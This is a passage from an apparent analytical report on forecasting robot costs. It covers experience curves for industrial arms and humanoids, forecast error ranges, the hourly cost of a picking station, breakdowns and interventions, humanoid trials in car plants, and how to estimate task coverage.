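The $93,000 figure is probably the best guide here to what a business pays for a humanoid meant for work, before integration and maintenance costs. Most humanoids don't go to such buyers. 财新网's *宇树发布上市后首份财报 营收增速放缓、利润下降* (2026) reports that Unitree's robots go mainly to commercial shows and research. 胡's *宇树科技股价坐上“过山车”，人形机器人泡沫破了？* (2026) cites Counterpoint Research figures showing that manufacturing took 13% of humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, and warehousing and logistics took 5%. A forecaster who assumes that a $12,000 robot can work a factory shift is crediting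 it with the abilities of a different machine.

### The experience curve

Forecasters usually extend a price into the future with an experience curve, which assumes that unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative output doubles. That percentage is called the learning rate, *L*. Cumulative output is the number of units ever made, including those since scrapped.

After *n* doublings, a cost that began at *C*₀ has become

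*C* = *C*₀(1 − *L*)ⁿ.

If cumulative output has grown from *Q*₀ to *Q*, the number of doublings is *n* = log₂(*Q*/*Q*₀). Substituting this and writing *b* for −log₂(1 − *L*) gives the standard form,

*C* = *C*₀(*Q*/*Q*₀)⁻ᵇ, with *L* = 1 − 2⁻ᵇ.

A learning rate of 20%, for instance, means *b* = 0.32. On a graph with two logarithmic axes, the curve becomes a straight line with slope −*b*.

The forecast then depends on how quickly cumulative output doubles. Manufacturers supplied about 5.1 million industrial robots from 2014 to 2025. Assuming they had supplied 2.5 million before that, the total was 7.6 million by the end of 2025. If installations follow the IFR's outlook to 2029 and keep growing at the same pace afterwards, cumulative output will reach about 11.4 million by the end of 2030, which is 0.6 of a doubling, and won't double until 2034.

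Manufacturers had built few humanoids by the end of 2025, perhaps 20,000, based on Denain and Rivière's estimate that 16,000 were made that year. Modest sales growth might double that total four times by the end of 2030, to 320,000. Seven doublings by then, to about 2.6 million, would require production close to the 1.5 million a year that Denain and Rivière consider achievable if demand jumps. Some of this growth has already happened. According to 胡, Unitree had produced 18,000 two-legged humanoids by July 2026, more than three times as many as it had sold by the end of 2025.

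The table applies three learning rates to an arm that starts at $31,000 and a humanoid that starts at $24,000. The 50% rate is about what the investment firm ARK assumed for industrial robots.

| Learning rate | *b* | Arm in 2030 (0.6 doublings) | Humanoid in 2030 (4 doublings) | Humanoid in 2030 (7 doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15 | $29,200 | $15,700 | $11,500 |
| 20% | 0.32 | $27,200 | $9,800 | $5,000 |
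| 50% | 1.00 | $20,700 | $1,500 | $190 |

At 10% or 20%, the arm gets only slightly cheaper by 2030, while the humanoid's price falls by a third to four-fifths. This is why forecasts of very cheap robots concentrate on humanoids. The bottom right figure of $190 is unrealistic, since nobody will sell a machine with more than twenty motors at that price. The formula sets no minimum price, but the cost of materials and of parts from mature industries limits how far the price can fall.

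North American prices provide a rough check on the arm's learning rate. Under the same assumption about early output, cumulative world robot output slightly more than doubled between 2017 and 2025, while the average value per robot in North America fell by 14% in real terms. This implies a learning rate of about 13%. The true rate could well be different because the mix of robots changed, but a 50% rate would have cut real prices by about half.

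### Why fitted curves mislead

Researchers usually estimate the learning rate by fitting a line to past prices and output. The line often fits very well, but a close fit is weaker evidence for the estimate than it seems.

One reason is that cumulative output and time rise together. If cumulative output grows at a steady rate *g*, so that *Q* = *Q*₀eᵍᵗ, the experience curve becomes *C* = *C*₀e⁻ᵇᵍᵗ. Cost then falls by a fixed percentage each year, and we can't tell from the data whether production or time caused the fall. Cheaper batteries and chips, for example, lower the cost of making a humanoid no matter how many have been built. Causation can also run the other way, because lower prices increase sales.

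The experience curve and the time trend give different forecasts once production speeds up. Suppose a cost has fallen by 20% a year while cumulative output doubled every year, so both models fit the past perfectly. If cumulative output then starts to double every six months, the experience curve predicts that the cost will fall to 11% of its current level in five years, while the time trend predicts 33%.

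Prices also include profit, which can change for reasons unrelated to learning. RethinkX cites a fall in one leading manufacturer's average humanoid price from about $85,000 in 2023 to $25,000 in 2025 as evidence of an experience curve. The figures match Unitree's. Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone* gives the company's early sales, and 郑 (2026), in *宇树科技 IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发*, gives its gross margins (the share of revenue left after production costs). Together with 张's revenue figures, these can be used to estimate what each robot cost to make.

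| Unitree humanoids | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold | 5 | 410 | about 5,200 |
| Average price (yuan) | 593,000 | 261,000 | 166,000 |
| Gross margin | 87.7% | 69.3% | 63.2% |
| Implied cost per robot (yuan) | 73,000 | 80,000 | 61,000 |

The average price of a Unitree humanoid fell by 72% in two years, but the implied production cost fell by only 16%. The 2023 cost is unreliable because it is based on only five robots, so 2024 to 2025 is a better comparison. Over that year, the cost fell by 24% and the price by 36%. Part of this decline may come from a shift to smaller machines, since the G1 arrived in May 2024 and costs less to make than the earlier, full-size H1. Buyers now pay far less for a Unitree humanoid, as RethinkX says, but most of the drop reflects a lower profit per robot and a smaller model, and neither profit nor size can shrink indefinitely.

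Unitree could still cut prices even if learning did not lower its production costs. At its 2025 margin, it could have halved its average price and still covered those costs. Its margin has continued to shrink. Z Finance's *宇树上市首份季报* (2026) reports that company-wide gross margin fell from 58.4% to 50.6% over the first three quarters of 2026.

UBTECH's accounts show the opposite pattern. 王's growth figures imply that the company sold 45 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2025 at about 849,000 yuan each. A year later the average price was 641,000 yuan, a fall of 25%. Meanwhile, the gross margin rose from 47.3% to 66.8%, so the implied cost per robot more than halved, from 447,000 to 213,000 yuan. The fall in price therefore understates the fall in cost, though 45 robots is again a small base.

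The third problem is that the earliest robots dominate the fit. Unitree's cumulative sales went from 5 to 5,632, or about ten doublings, and more than six of those took place by the end of 2024, when it had sold 415. A line fitted to its prices gives a learning rate of about 12%. But Unitree's engineers could also learn from humanoids that other companies had already built and from Unitree's own four-legged robots. If we instead count every maker's humanoids, and assume that there were 1,000 in the world in 2023 and 20,000 in 2025, the same prices give a learning rate of 25%. Implied production costs and Unitree's own sales give a rate of 7% from 2024 to 2025. The data are not enough to choose between these rates, which over seven doublings lead to prices between 13% and 60% of today's.

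### Attaching an error range

Researchers have measured the errors of such forecasts by fitting a trend to the data available at some past date and comparing the forecast with what followed. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, did this for 62 technologies with six formulas. The experience curve gave the best forecasts, but assuming a fixed percentage fall per year did nearly as well, because production of most of the technologies had grown exponentially. Errors grew with the length of the forecast.

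Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, turned those errors into a formula. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that it follows a trend but receives a random shock each year, and that later years don't undo the shock. They tested this on 53 technologies and found that it predicted the size of forecast errors well. In its simplest form,

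standard error of ln *C* = *s*√(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*),

where *s* is the typical size of the yearly shocks, *τ* is the number of years ahead, and *m* is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term is the accumulation of future shocks. The second is the chance that the estimated trend was wrong to begin with, and it takes over in long forecasts from short records.

The trend gives a price of $27,200 for the arm in 2030. If *s* is 8% and the trend comes from ten yearly changes, the standard error five years ahead is 0.08 × √(5 + 25/10) = 0.22. A 90% range extends 1.83 standard errors either way (from Student's *t* distribution with nine degrees of freedom), which means dividing and multiplying the price by 1.5. The forecast becomes $18,000 to $41,000, so there is a real chance that the price will be higher than today's even though the trend is downward. Farmer and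 Lafond also found that good and bad years tend to come in runs, which widens the range further.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2018), in *How Well Do Experience Curves Predict Technological Progress?*, extended the method to experience curves and tested it on 51 products and technologies. Their version replaces *τ*²/*m* with

(total future growth in ln *Q*)² ÷ (sum of squared past yearly growth in ln *Q*).

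If output keeps growing at its old rate, the two expressions are equal. If it grows twice as fast, the term becomes four times as large, because the forecaster applies the estimated learning rate to twice as many doublings. In the arm example, this would increase the standard error by about 40%. The formula also treats future output as known, so uncertainty about production would add further error.

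For humanoids, the record is too short for either formula to be much use by itself. Unitree's accounts provide only two yearly price changes. With *m* = 2, the multiplier for a 90% range is 6.3 instead of 1.8. Even if the yearly shocks were as small as 8%, the simpler formula would give a range extending a factor of eight in each direction, so a forecast of $9,800 would have a range of $1,200 to $81,000.

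The alternative is to borrow the missing numbers from other technologies and label them as assumptions. Learning rates of 10% to 20% and four to seven doublings give a price of $5,000 to $15,700 in 2030. If yearly shocks average 15%, the range widens over five years to roughly $3,000 to $27,000, which includes the 2025 average of $24,000. Even this range is probably too narrow, because only technologies that survived for years have a price series to study, and humanoids may not survive that long. The range also assumes a machine like those Unitree sold in 2025. If makers spend their savings on better hands and longer-lasting joints, buyers will get a better robot, but the average price will fall more slowly.

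## Turning a purchase price into a cost per hour of work

Employers pay people by the hour but buy robots outright, so comparing the two requires converting the robot's price into an hourly cost. The quickest way is to divide the price by the hours the robot will run. An industrial arm that costs $31,000, the average unit value, and runs 4,000 hours a year for eight years comes to 97 cents an hour. A fuller calculation for the same arm gives about $20, and most of the difference comes from factors other than the arm's price.

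### Building the formula

The fuller calculation starts from the installed cost instead of the price of the robot alone. A company that spends this money either pays interest on a loan or gives up what it could have earned elsewhere. The yearly capital charge allows for this. It is the equal yearly payment that would repay the installed cost with interest over the robot's service life:

*K* = *I* × *r* ÷ [1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ᴺ],

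where *I* is the installed cost, *r* is the interest rate and *N* is the service life in years. At 8% over eight years, the charge is 17.4% of the installed cost. Without interest it would be 12.5%.

The running costs are maintenance, energy, software and attendants, who clear faults and keep the robot supplied. Adding these costs to the capital charge gives the total cost for a year.

Dividing that total by the scheduled hours would give the cost of an hour on the timetable. But the robot stands still for some of those hours, and in the rest it may work more slowly than a person. The full formula is therefore

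cost per human-equivalent hour = (*K* + maintenance + energy + software + attendants) ÷ (scheduled hours × availability × speed relative to a person).

The last two terms multiply. A robot that is available 90% of the time and works at 70% of human speed does 63% of a person's work in each scheduled hour, which raises every cost in the numerator by 59% per hour of human-equivalent work. The formula covers only the tasks that the robot can do, so people still have to handle the rest.

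### Choosing the inputs

Integration often costs more than the robot itself. The IFR's three-to-one ratio of system sales to robot sales suggests an average installed cost of about $93,000 for a $31,000 arm. Individual projects can differ greatly from this average. A small arm that loads one machine might need little more than a gripper and a stand, while a welding cell needs fixtures, fencing and a lot of programming.

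Humanoids might avoid some of this expense. *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026), a study by the management consultancy Roland Berger, argues that they can work in processes designed for people, without costly redesign of the product or the factory. Someone still has to connect them to the plant's control systems and show that they are safe around workers. Roland Berger notes that existing safety standards don't apply to humanoids.

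Figures for maintenance are mostly guesses. Todd allows 33% of a humanoid's price each year, reasoning that maintaining a car can easily cost 10% of its price and a robot is more complex. Hands are a particular expense because advanced ones last less than a year in volume applications, according to Roland Berger. It estimates that the parts for an advanced humanoid's hands will cost about $1,400 in 2035. At that price, replacing the hands every year would add about 35 cents to each of 4,000 scheduled hours, and it will add more until hands become that cheap.

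The IFR assumes that industrial robots last 12 years, whereas Seba and colleagues use a service life of three years for early humanoids. They think these robots could work for longer, but that owners will replace them with better ones. The old robots may have some resale value, which would slightly reduce the capital charge.

### A picking station

Suppose a warehouse installs an arm that moves items from bins to boxes. The arm costs $31,000 and the complete station $93,000. The warehouse expects the station to last eight years and uses an interest rate of 8%. Annual upkeep, including maintenance, energy and software, is 10% of the installed cost, or $9,300. That is 30% of the arm's price, close to Todd's ratio. The station is scheduled for two shifts, or 4,000 hours a year, is available 90% of that time, and works at 70% of human speed. One attendant, who costs $30 an hour, looks after five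 stations. Apart from the arm's price and the threefold multiple for integration, these figures are illustrative assumptions.

The station does 4,000 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 2,520 human-equivalent hours of work a year.

| | Cost per year | Cost per human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | $5,394 | $2.10 |
| Integration, tooling and safety equipment | $10,789 | $4.30 |
| Upkeep | $9,300 | $3.70 |
| Share of an attendant | $24,000 | $9.50 |
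| **Total** | **$49,483** | **$19.60** |

The station is cheaper than a worker who costs $30 an hour. The arm accounts for only about a tenth of the station's cost, and almost half goes to paying a person to watch the station. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Change | Cost per human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|
| None | $19.60 |
| Arm at half price | $18.60 |
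| Arm free | $17.50 |
| Service life of 12 years | $18.10 |
| Service life of 5 years | $22.50 |
| One attendant for ten stations | $14.90 |
| Same speed as a person | $13.70 |
| One shift a day (2,000 hours a year) | $29.70 |

Halving the arm's price saves about $1 an hour, while halving the attendance saves nearly $5. Extending the price trend at a 20% learning rate would bring the arm down to $27,200 by 2030, saving 26 cents an hour. A forecaster could therefore get the price trend for this kind of robot badly wrong and still be nearly right about the hourly cost. An error about speed or shifts would throw off the estimate far more. With only one shift a day, the station costs about as much as the worker.

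Software can change these figures even when the hardware stays the same. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's latest robot model in November. In the company's tests, it completes tasks 20% to 30% faster than earlier models. If new software made the picking station 25% faster and nothing else changed, the cost would fall to $15.70. That would save the warehouse nearly four times as much as halving the price of the arm.

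### Breakdowns and stopped lines

Engineers usually calculate availability as

availability = MTBF ÷ (MTBF + MTTR),

where MTBF is the mean time between failures, counted in running hours, and MTTR is the mean time to repair, including any wait for a technician or a part. An arm that runs for 45 hours and then takes five hours to repair has an availability of 90%. So does an arm that jams every 45 minutes and takes five minutes to clear. The cost of the two can be very different, because the arm that jams needs somebody close by for the whole shift.

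Recharging also takes time out of the schedule. Roland Berger reports that current humanoids run for two to eight hours per charge, and a fast charge takes 30 to 60 minutes. A robot that works for two hours and charges for one is available 67% of the time, even if it never breaks down. With eight hours of work and half an hour of charging, the figure is 94%. Swapping batteries would avoid most of this lost time. Frequent fast charging also shortens the battery's life.

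Availability falls quickly when machines depend on each other. If ten stations stand in series with no stock of parts between them, the line runs only when all ten are working. If each is available 98% of the time and they fail independently, the line is available

0.98¹⁰ = 0.82,

or 82% of the time. (The figure is 83% if a station can fail only while the line is running.) A buffer of parts between stations helps, because the rest of the line can carry on while someone clears a short jam. It would have to be very large to cover a five-hour repair.

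A breakdown can therefore cost much more than its repair. Suppose a gripper fails, and a technician who costs $50 an hour spends two hours fitting a $400 replacement. The repair costs $500. If the robot feeds a line that earns $5,000 an hour after materials, and the factory can't make up the lost production later, the stoppage costs another $10,000. The formula above covers the repair in its maintenance term and the robot's own lost work in its availability term, but neither term includes the $10,000 lost while the line's other workers and machines waited.

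One stoppage like this a year would add about $4 to the picking station's cost per human-equivalent hour. In most warehouses it would add much less, because other stations could take over the orders. A robot can therefore be a good investment in a warehouse but a bad one on an assembly line, even if it fails equally often in both.

### Interventions

Many stops have nothing to do with broken hardware. The robot drops an item, picks up two at once or can't find a grip, and a person has to sort it out. Developers usually report how often their robots succeed, but the cost depends on how many failures there are in an hour:

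failures per hour = cycles per hour × (1 − success rate).

A station that makes 600 picks an hour and succeeds 96% of the time has 24 failures an hour. If an attendant needs 30 seconds for each failure, one station takes up 12 minutes of every hour, and five stations take up the whole hour. The assumption of one attendant for five stations is therefore roughly consistent with a 96% success rate, but it allows no time for walking between stations.

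Raising the success rate by three percentage points, to 99%, would leave six failures an hour, and one attendant could in principle look after 20 stations. The cost of the example station would then fall from $19.60 to about $12.50 an hour. This saving of about $7 an hour is more than three times what would be saved if the arm were free.

These calculations assume that the robot sets the problem item aside and continues with the next one. If it stops and waits for help, each failure also takes up robot time. Faults come at irregular intervals, so two or three stations will sometimes be waiting for the same attendant. Under the standard queueing model for this situation, in which the times between faults and the times to clear them vary randomly around their averages, five such stations would run only 72% of the time. Combined with the 90% availability already assumed, this raises the cost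 to about $27 an hour.

It is hard to interpret a robot's success rate without knowing how fast it works and what happens after a failure. At 96% success, a robot fails 24 times an hour if it runs ten cycles a minute, but only 2.4 times an hour if it runs one.

### Humanoids in car plants

Robots in a recent trial at Mercedes-Benz reportedly achieved this success rate. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes how Google DeepMind and the robot maker Apptronik put Apollo 2 humanoids on production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robots did kitting, which means collecting the parts workers will need further down the line. They took loose metal brackets from bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line required. One AI model kept track of the overall task while Gemini Robotics 2.5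 controlled the arms and hands.

The robots worked autonomously and succeeded 96% of the time. Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, said that a few weeks of additional training had improved performance markedly, and that performance dropped only slightly when the robots moved to the real production line. This suggests that integration could cost less, because weeks of training are much cheaper than months of custom engineering.

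However, the companies called the trial a proof of concept, and 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports that they didn't disclose how long it lasted, how many attempts the robots made or how fast the line ran. If the robots succeeded in 24 out of 25 attempts, their true success rate could plausibly be from 80% to 99%, while 960 out of 1,000 would narrow the range to 95% to 97%. Press accounts also don't specify whether the 96% refers to single brackets or complete kits. If it refers to brackets, a kit of ten would be correct only about two-thirds of the time. Without the speed of the line, outsiders can't calculate how many interventions the robots needed per hour.

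The electronics and car company Xiaomi has reported similar success rates from its own car plant. According to Gasgoo's *"Cyber Workers" Building Cars* (2026), Xiaomi's humanoids reached 90% when sorting console covers and folding bins, and 98% at a station that fits self-tapping nuts. People reached 99% at that station, so the robots failed about twice as often.

More is known about running time at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes an 11-month deployment of Figure 02 humanoids, which placed sheet-metal parts on a fixture for welding. The robots worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts. Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) reports that there were two robots.

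Figure AI set three targets for its robot: finish a cycle of three parts in 84 seconds, place all three correctly in more than 99% of cycles, and need no human interventions during a shift. A ten-hour shift has room for about 430 cycles, so even a robot with 99% accuracy would get about four wrong. To meet the third target, it would have to correct them all by itself.

The company didn't publish its results against these targets, as Assembly Magazine also noted. The robots loaded 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours, which is about 72 an hour, or one cycle of three parts every 150 seconds. At the target pace, they would have loaded almost 130 an hour. The robots may have been too slow, or the welding robots or the line may have kept them waiting. In either case, the cost per part should be based on 72 an hour, because the owner also pays for the waiting time.

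Figure AI reports "minimal hardware failures", most often in the forearm, but gives no number, so we can't calculate the mean time between failures. The two robots ran for a combined 1,250 hours before the company retired the model, which is only 6% of the 20,000 hours that Seba and colleagues assume a single humanoid will work in its life. Even if neither robot had failed in that time, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that failures happen less often than about once every 420 hours, assuming a constant failure rate.

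Engineers redesigned the wrist electronics for the next model, Figure 03, to remove the parts that had caused trouble. In *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, Torka announced that Figure 03 would sort parts into trolleys at the same plant, a task much like the one at Mercedes-Benz. Figure AI's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* (2026) describes the robot pulling a heavy cart and adjusting to parts that have shifted in their bins. Neither account gives running hours, a success rate or a count of interventions.

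Tesla has also had trouble with hands. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*, relays a report that the hands of its Optimus humanoid break, even as the company builds several hundred robots a week. A month later, Tesla was aiming to deliver the first robots to customers in late 2027. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, attributes the delay to hands, durability and AI. Hands and forearms have many small moving parts in little space, and a humanoid uses them in nearly everything it does. How long they last may therefore determine a humanoid's availability more than how long its legs or body last.

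### Published hourly costs

Several forecasters have published hourly costs for humanoids, ranging from under $1 to $10. They use similar arithmetic, so most of the disagreement comes from a few inputs.

Todd starts with a $10,000 robot, a price that assumes production a thousand times today's level. Over three years of non-stop work, the hardware costs 38 cents an hour. Maintenance at 33% of the price per year adds another 38 cents and electricity adds 3, for a total of 79 cents before AI. Todd estimates that running the AI would initially add up to $10 an hour, based on what OpenAI charged for its o1 model, and expects this to fall by about two-thirds each year. On those assumptions, AI makes up more than 90% of the hourly cost at the start, and the total drops below $1 within four years.

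Seba and colleagues get their $2 to $10 per hour by dividing a lifetime cost of $40,000 to $200,000, including running costs and financing, by 20,000 hours. That is 7,000 hours a year for three years, rounded down. The estimate assumes that a robot does as much work in each hour as a person. Voigt and Haddadin's projection for assembly implies that two robot arms do between half and two-thirds of what a person does in an hour. At those speeds, the same robots would cost $3 to $20 per human-equivalent hour.

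Roland Berger projects about $2 an hour for an advanced humanoid that costs $20,000 to $30,000 in 2035, including training. It doesn't state the service life or the yearly hours, and very different assumptions would fit that figure. A $25,000 robot costs $2 an hour if it works 12,500 hours, about three years of double shifts, and needs no maintenance. It costs $1.90 an hour if it works non-stop for three years with the maintenance that Todd assumes. A buyer who runs two shifts for three years and pays for maintenance would spend more than $2 an hour.

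The market research firm IDTechEx is more explicit about the importance of utilisation, the share of time the robot is in use. In *Humanoid Robots Show Clearer ROI, But Commercial Success Depends on Effective Output* (2026), it expects the average price to fall from $114,700 in 2024 to $37,000 in 2030, and the cost to drop below $5 an hour around then in highly utilised industrial settings. It doesn't publish the service life it assumes. With a three-year life and Todd's maintenance ratio, the robot would have to run about 4,900 hours a year to reach $5 an hour. With a single shift of 2,000 hours a year, it would cost about $12 an hour.

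IDTechEx also estimates that a humanoid bought in 2026 could pay for itself in about six months at high utilisation. If the price it forecasts falls by the same percentage every year, the robot would cost about $79,000 in 2026. To save that much in six months, the robot would have to do the work of between two and three full-time employees who cost $30 an hour, even if it cost nothing to run.

The next table applies the picking station's conditions to all four robots: 4,000 scheduled hours, 90% availability and 70% of human speed. It assumes a three-year life, 8% interest, yearly maintenance of 33% of the price, and no integration or AI costs. For the robot from Seba and colleagues, it simply spreads their lifetime cost figure over three years. The last column adds the cost of one attendant for every five robots.

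| Estimate | Published cost per hour | Under the station's conditions | With an attendant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd, $10,000 robot | under $1 | $3 | $12 |
| Roland Berger, $25,000 robot | about $2 | $7 | $17 |
| IDTechEx, $37,000 robot | under $5 | $11 | $20 |
| Seba and colleagues, $40,000–200,000 over its life | $2–10 | $5–26 | $15–36 |

Some of these robots would be built in the 2030s and may well be faster and more reliable than the picking station. But none of the published calculations includes the cost of human help, which adds $9.50 an hour per robot regardless of purchase price. For Todd's robot to work for $4 an hour under these conditions, one attendant would have to look after more than 40 robots.

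## Estimating which tasks a robot can cover

Besides the hourly cost, a forecast needs an estimate of task coverage, the share of a job's working time spent on tasks the robot can do. To estimate coverage, a forecaster splits the job into tasks, finds out how long people spend on each, and works out the cost of automating each one separately.

### Weighting tasks by time

The basic formula is

coverage = Σ *w*ⱼ*c*ⱼ,

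where *w*ⱼ is the share of working time that people spend on task *j*, and *c*ⱼ is the share of that task the robot can do at acceptable speed and quality. The table splits up the work of an imaginary warehouse. A real warehouse could get the shares from its scanner records, or from a few days with a stopwatch.

| Task | What people do | Share of working time |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving | Unload deliveries and check them in | 10% |
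| Stowing | Put stock into storage | 15% |
| Picking | Take ordered items out of storage | 35% |
| Packing | Box and label orders | 15% |
| Sorting | Separate parcels by destination | 8% |
| Loading | Fill outgoing trucks | 10% |
| Handling exceptions | Deal with damaged, missing or mislabelled goods | 7% |

A robot that can receive, sort and load does three of the seven tasks, or 43%, but these take up only 28% of working time. A robot that can only pick does one of the seven, but that task takes up 35% of working time. Forecasts that count tasks can therefore rank robots in the wrong order.

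To estimate coverage across a whole economy, researchers usually take task lists from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's occupational database, which lists about 18 tasks for each occupation. Some studies weight tasks by O*NET's importance ratings instead of by the time workers spend on them. This gives too much weight to tasks that are vital but quick, such as checking that a truck's brakes are on before loading it.

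### The coverage cost curve

Robots can do some tasks much more cheaply than others. If we rank tasks by the cost of automating an hour of each and add up their shares of working time, we get a coverage cost curve. Some tasks need splitting first, because part of the task is much harder than the rest. The costs below are invented, except for the $20 for picking rigid items, which is roughly the cost of the picking station in the previous section.

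| Work, cheapest first | Share of time | Cost per human-equivalent hour | Coverage so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting parcels | 8% | $12 | 8% |
| Picking rigid items | 20% | $20 | 28% |
| Receiving and loading uniform boxes | 12% | $26 | 40% |
| Packing | 15% | $38 | 55% |
| Stowing | 15% | $45 | 70% |
| Picking awkward items | 15% | $70 | 85% |
| Receiving and loading mixed goods | 8% | $90 | 93% |
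| Handling exceptions | 7% | No working system | |

If workers cost $30 an hour, it pays to automate 40% of the work. Halving all the robot costs would raise this to 70%, and halving them again would raise it to 93%. Further cuts would make no difference, since no robot in this example can handle exceptions at any price. A forecaster who assumes one hourly cost for the whole job will predict either no automation or full automation.

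### Why 75% of items is not 75% of the work

Suppliers often describe coverage as the share of items a robot can handle. Suppose people in a warehouse pick 72,000 items a day. Three-quarters of these, or 54,000, are rigid and easy to grip, and take people 63 hours to pick. The other 18,000, such as loose bags and tangled cables, take 12 seconds each, or 60 hours in total.

The warehouse gives the easy items to the picking stations from the previous section, which make 600 picks an hour and are available 90% of the time. Picking these items takes 100 station-hours. With one attendant for every five stations, the warehouse needs 20 hours of attendant work. Since the stations remove 63 hours of work, the warehouse saves 43 of the original 123 hours.

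The awkward items also arrive irregularly, and somebody has to be there when they do. If the people who pick them are busy only 80% of the time, 60 hours of picking requires 75 paid hours, and the total saving falls to 28 hours.

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Items the robots handle | 75% |
| Working time those items used to take | 51% |
| Working time saved after paying attendants | 35% |
| Working time saved after also paying for waiting | 23% |

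The warehouse could recover some of this loss by giving the waiting pickers other jobs. But it could not get near 75% unless the robots could handle the awkward items, which take up almost half the time.

### An early estimate from computer vision

*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) was among the first papers to estimate a coverage cost curve for AI. It estimates which tasks a business would save money by automating, whereas earlier research had mostly covered which tasks AI might be able to do. The researchers studied computer vision, software that interprets images, because its costs were easier to model than those of other kinds of AI.

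"Beyond AI Exposure" identifies 420 tasks in O*NET that consist of looking at something and judging it, such as inspecting products for defects. People who knew each job reported how accurate a worker has to be. The paper uses their answers to estimate the cost of building a system that accurate and running it for five years, including engineers, data and computing. A business would automate the task if the system cost less than the workers' time.

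In one example, a bakery employs five bakers who earn $48,000 a year each. Checking ingredients makes up about 6% of their job, so a camera that did it perfectly would save roughly $14,000 a year, but the engineering for a typical system cost $1.8 million up front.

The study found that only 23% of the pay for vision tasks in US businesses outside farming was worth automating. Vision tasks made up 1.6% of all pay, so this was about 0.4% of the total. In a "bare-bones" scenario, data and computing were free and a small team did the engineering, which cut engineering costs over five years from an estimated $2.9 million to about $0.7 million. Even then, the share worth automating rose only to 49%.

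The scale of deployment mattered more. A company with 5,000 employees, larger than 99.9% of US firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. If one system could do a task for every business in the country, automation would be profitable for 88% of vision work, measured by pay. The researchers doubted that vendors could reach this scale soon, because sales take effort and companies guard their data. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, a summary by members of the team, therefore predicts that automation will come quickly for tasks already worth automating and then slow down.

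The 88% figure would be too high for robots. A software company can copy a vision system almost for free, but every extra warehouse needs its own arms, grippers and maintenance. Deploying robots at more sites spreads out the engineering cost but doesn't remove the cost of the machines.

The 23% figure is a rough estimate. The researchers weighted tasks by O*NET's importance ratings, and for about 40% of tasks they had to extrapolate costs to accuracy levels beyond their data. They also counted each task as either fully automated or not automated at all.

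Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) removed that last restriction in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*. In their model, a business can buy a less accurate system and keep people for the cases it gets wrong. Partial automation is often the cheapest choice, because good accuracy is fairly cheap but near-perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more. They estimate that individual firms could profitably automate work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for vision tasks, mostly by automating tasks in part. The newer study also changed how it measured working time and complexity, so the drop from 23% to 11% doesn't show that automation has become less attractive since 2024.

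The technology has also changed since 2024. Svanberg and colleagues thought general models would lack data on many workplaces, so they were unlikely to replace specialised models entirely. If general models now need much less customisation, the engineering costs used to calculate the 23% estimate are out of date.

### How general-purpose robots could flatten the curve

The cost of automating an hour of task *j* is roughly

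*h* + *F*ⱼ ÷ *H*ⱼ,

where *h* is the hourly cost of the robot and its upkeep, *F*ⱼ is the yearly cost of the engineering specific to that task, and *H*ⱼ is the number of hours a year the task takes. Suppose the engineering costs $60,000. Spread over eight years at 8% interest, that is $10,400 a year. It adds $2 an hour to a picking task that takes 5,000 hours a year, but $21 an hour to a minor task that takes 500. This is one reason why factories automate a few big tasks and leave people to do many small ones.

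A general-purpose robot would replace most of that engineering with training that carries over from other tasks. If teaching it the minor task cost $5,000, the extra cost would be $1.70 an hour instead of $21. It could also do other work once the minor task was finished, whereas a dedicated machine would stand idle. Costs would therefore fall much more at the expensive end of the curve than at the cheap end.

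A flatter curve makes automation more sudden. Suppose a general-purpose robot could do all the warehouse work above apart from exceptions, at a cost of $35 an hour for every task. If workers cost $30 an hour, none of the warehouse work would be worth automating, but if the robot's cost fell by 15%, 93% of the work would be. The forecast date of automation would then depend on small errors in the estimated hourly cost, which matter much less when the curve is steep.

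Cheap training wouldn't flatten the curve completely. A robot that has learned to pick up tangled cables may drop them more often than it drops boxes, so hard tasks will still need more attendants.

### How far training carries over

In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) assessed robots on 14 tasks in industry, homes and navigation. They concluded in February that transfer, the ability to handle new objects, places and tasks, was the main obstacle to moving from demonstrations to useful work. In most demonstrations, developers had trained the robot on the task and in the setting shown. Speed mattered less, because a slow robot can work longer hours.

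Teaching a robot a new task already took far less work than a custom engineering project. The robot software company Physical Intelligence attempted a public challenge of household tasks, such as turning a key, and used under nine hours of task-specific data for most of them. The challenge's creator told Scientific American, in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, that an operator guides the robot through a task hundreds of times and developers then train a model on the recordings. Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded about 52% of the time, which is far below what a warehouse would accept.

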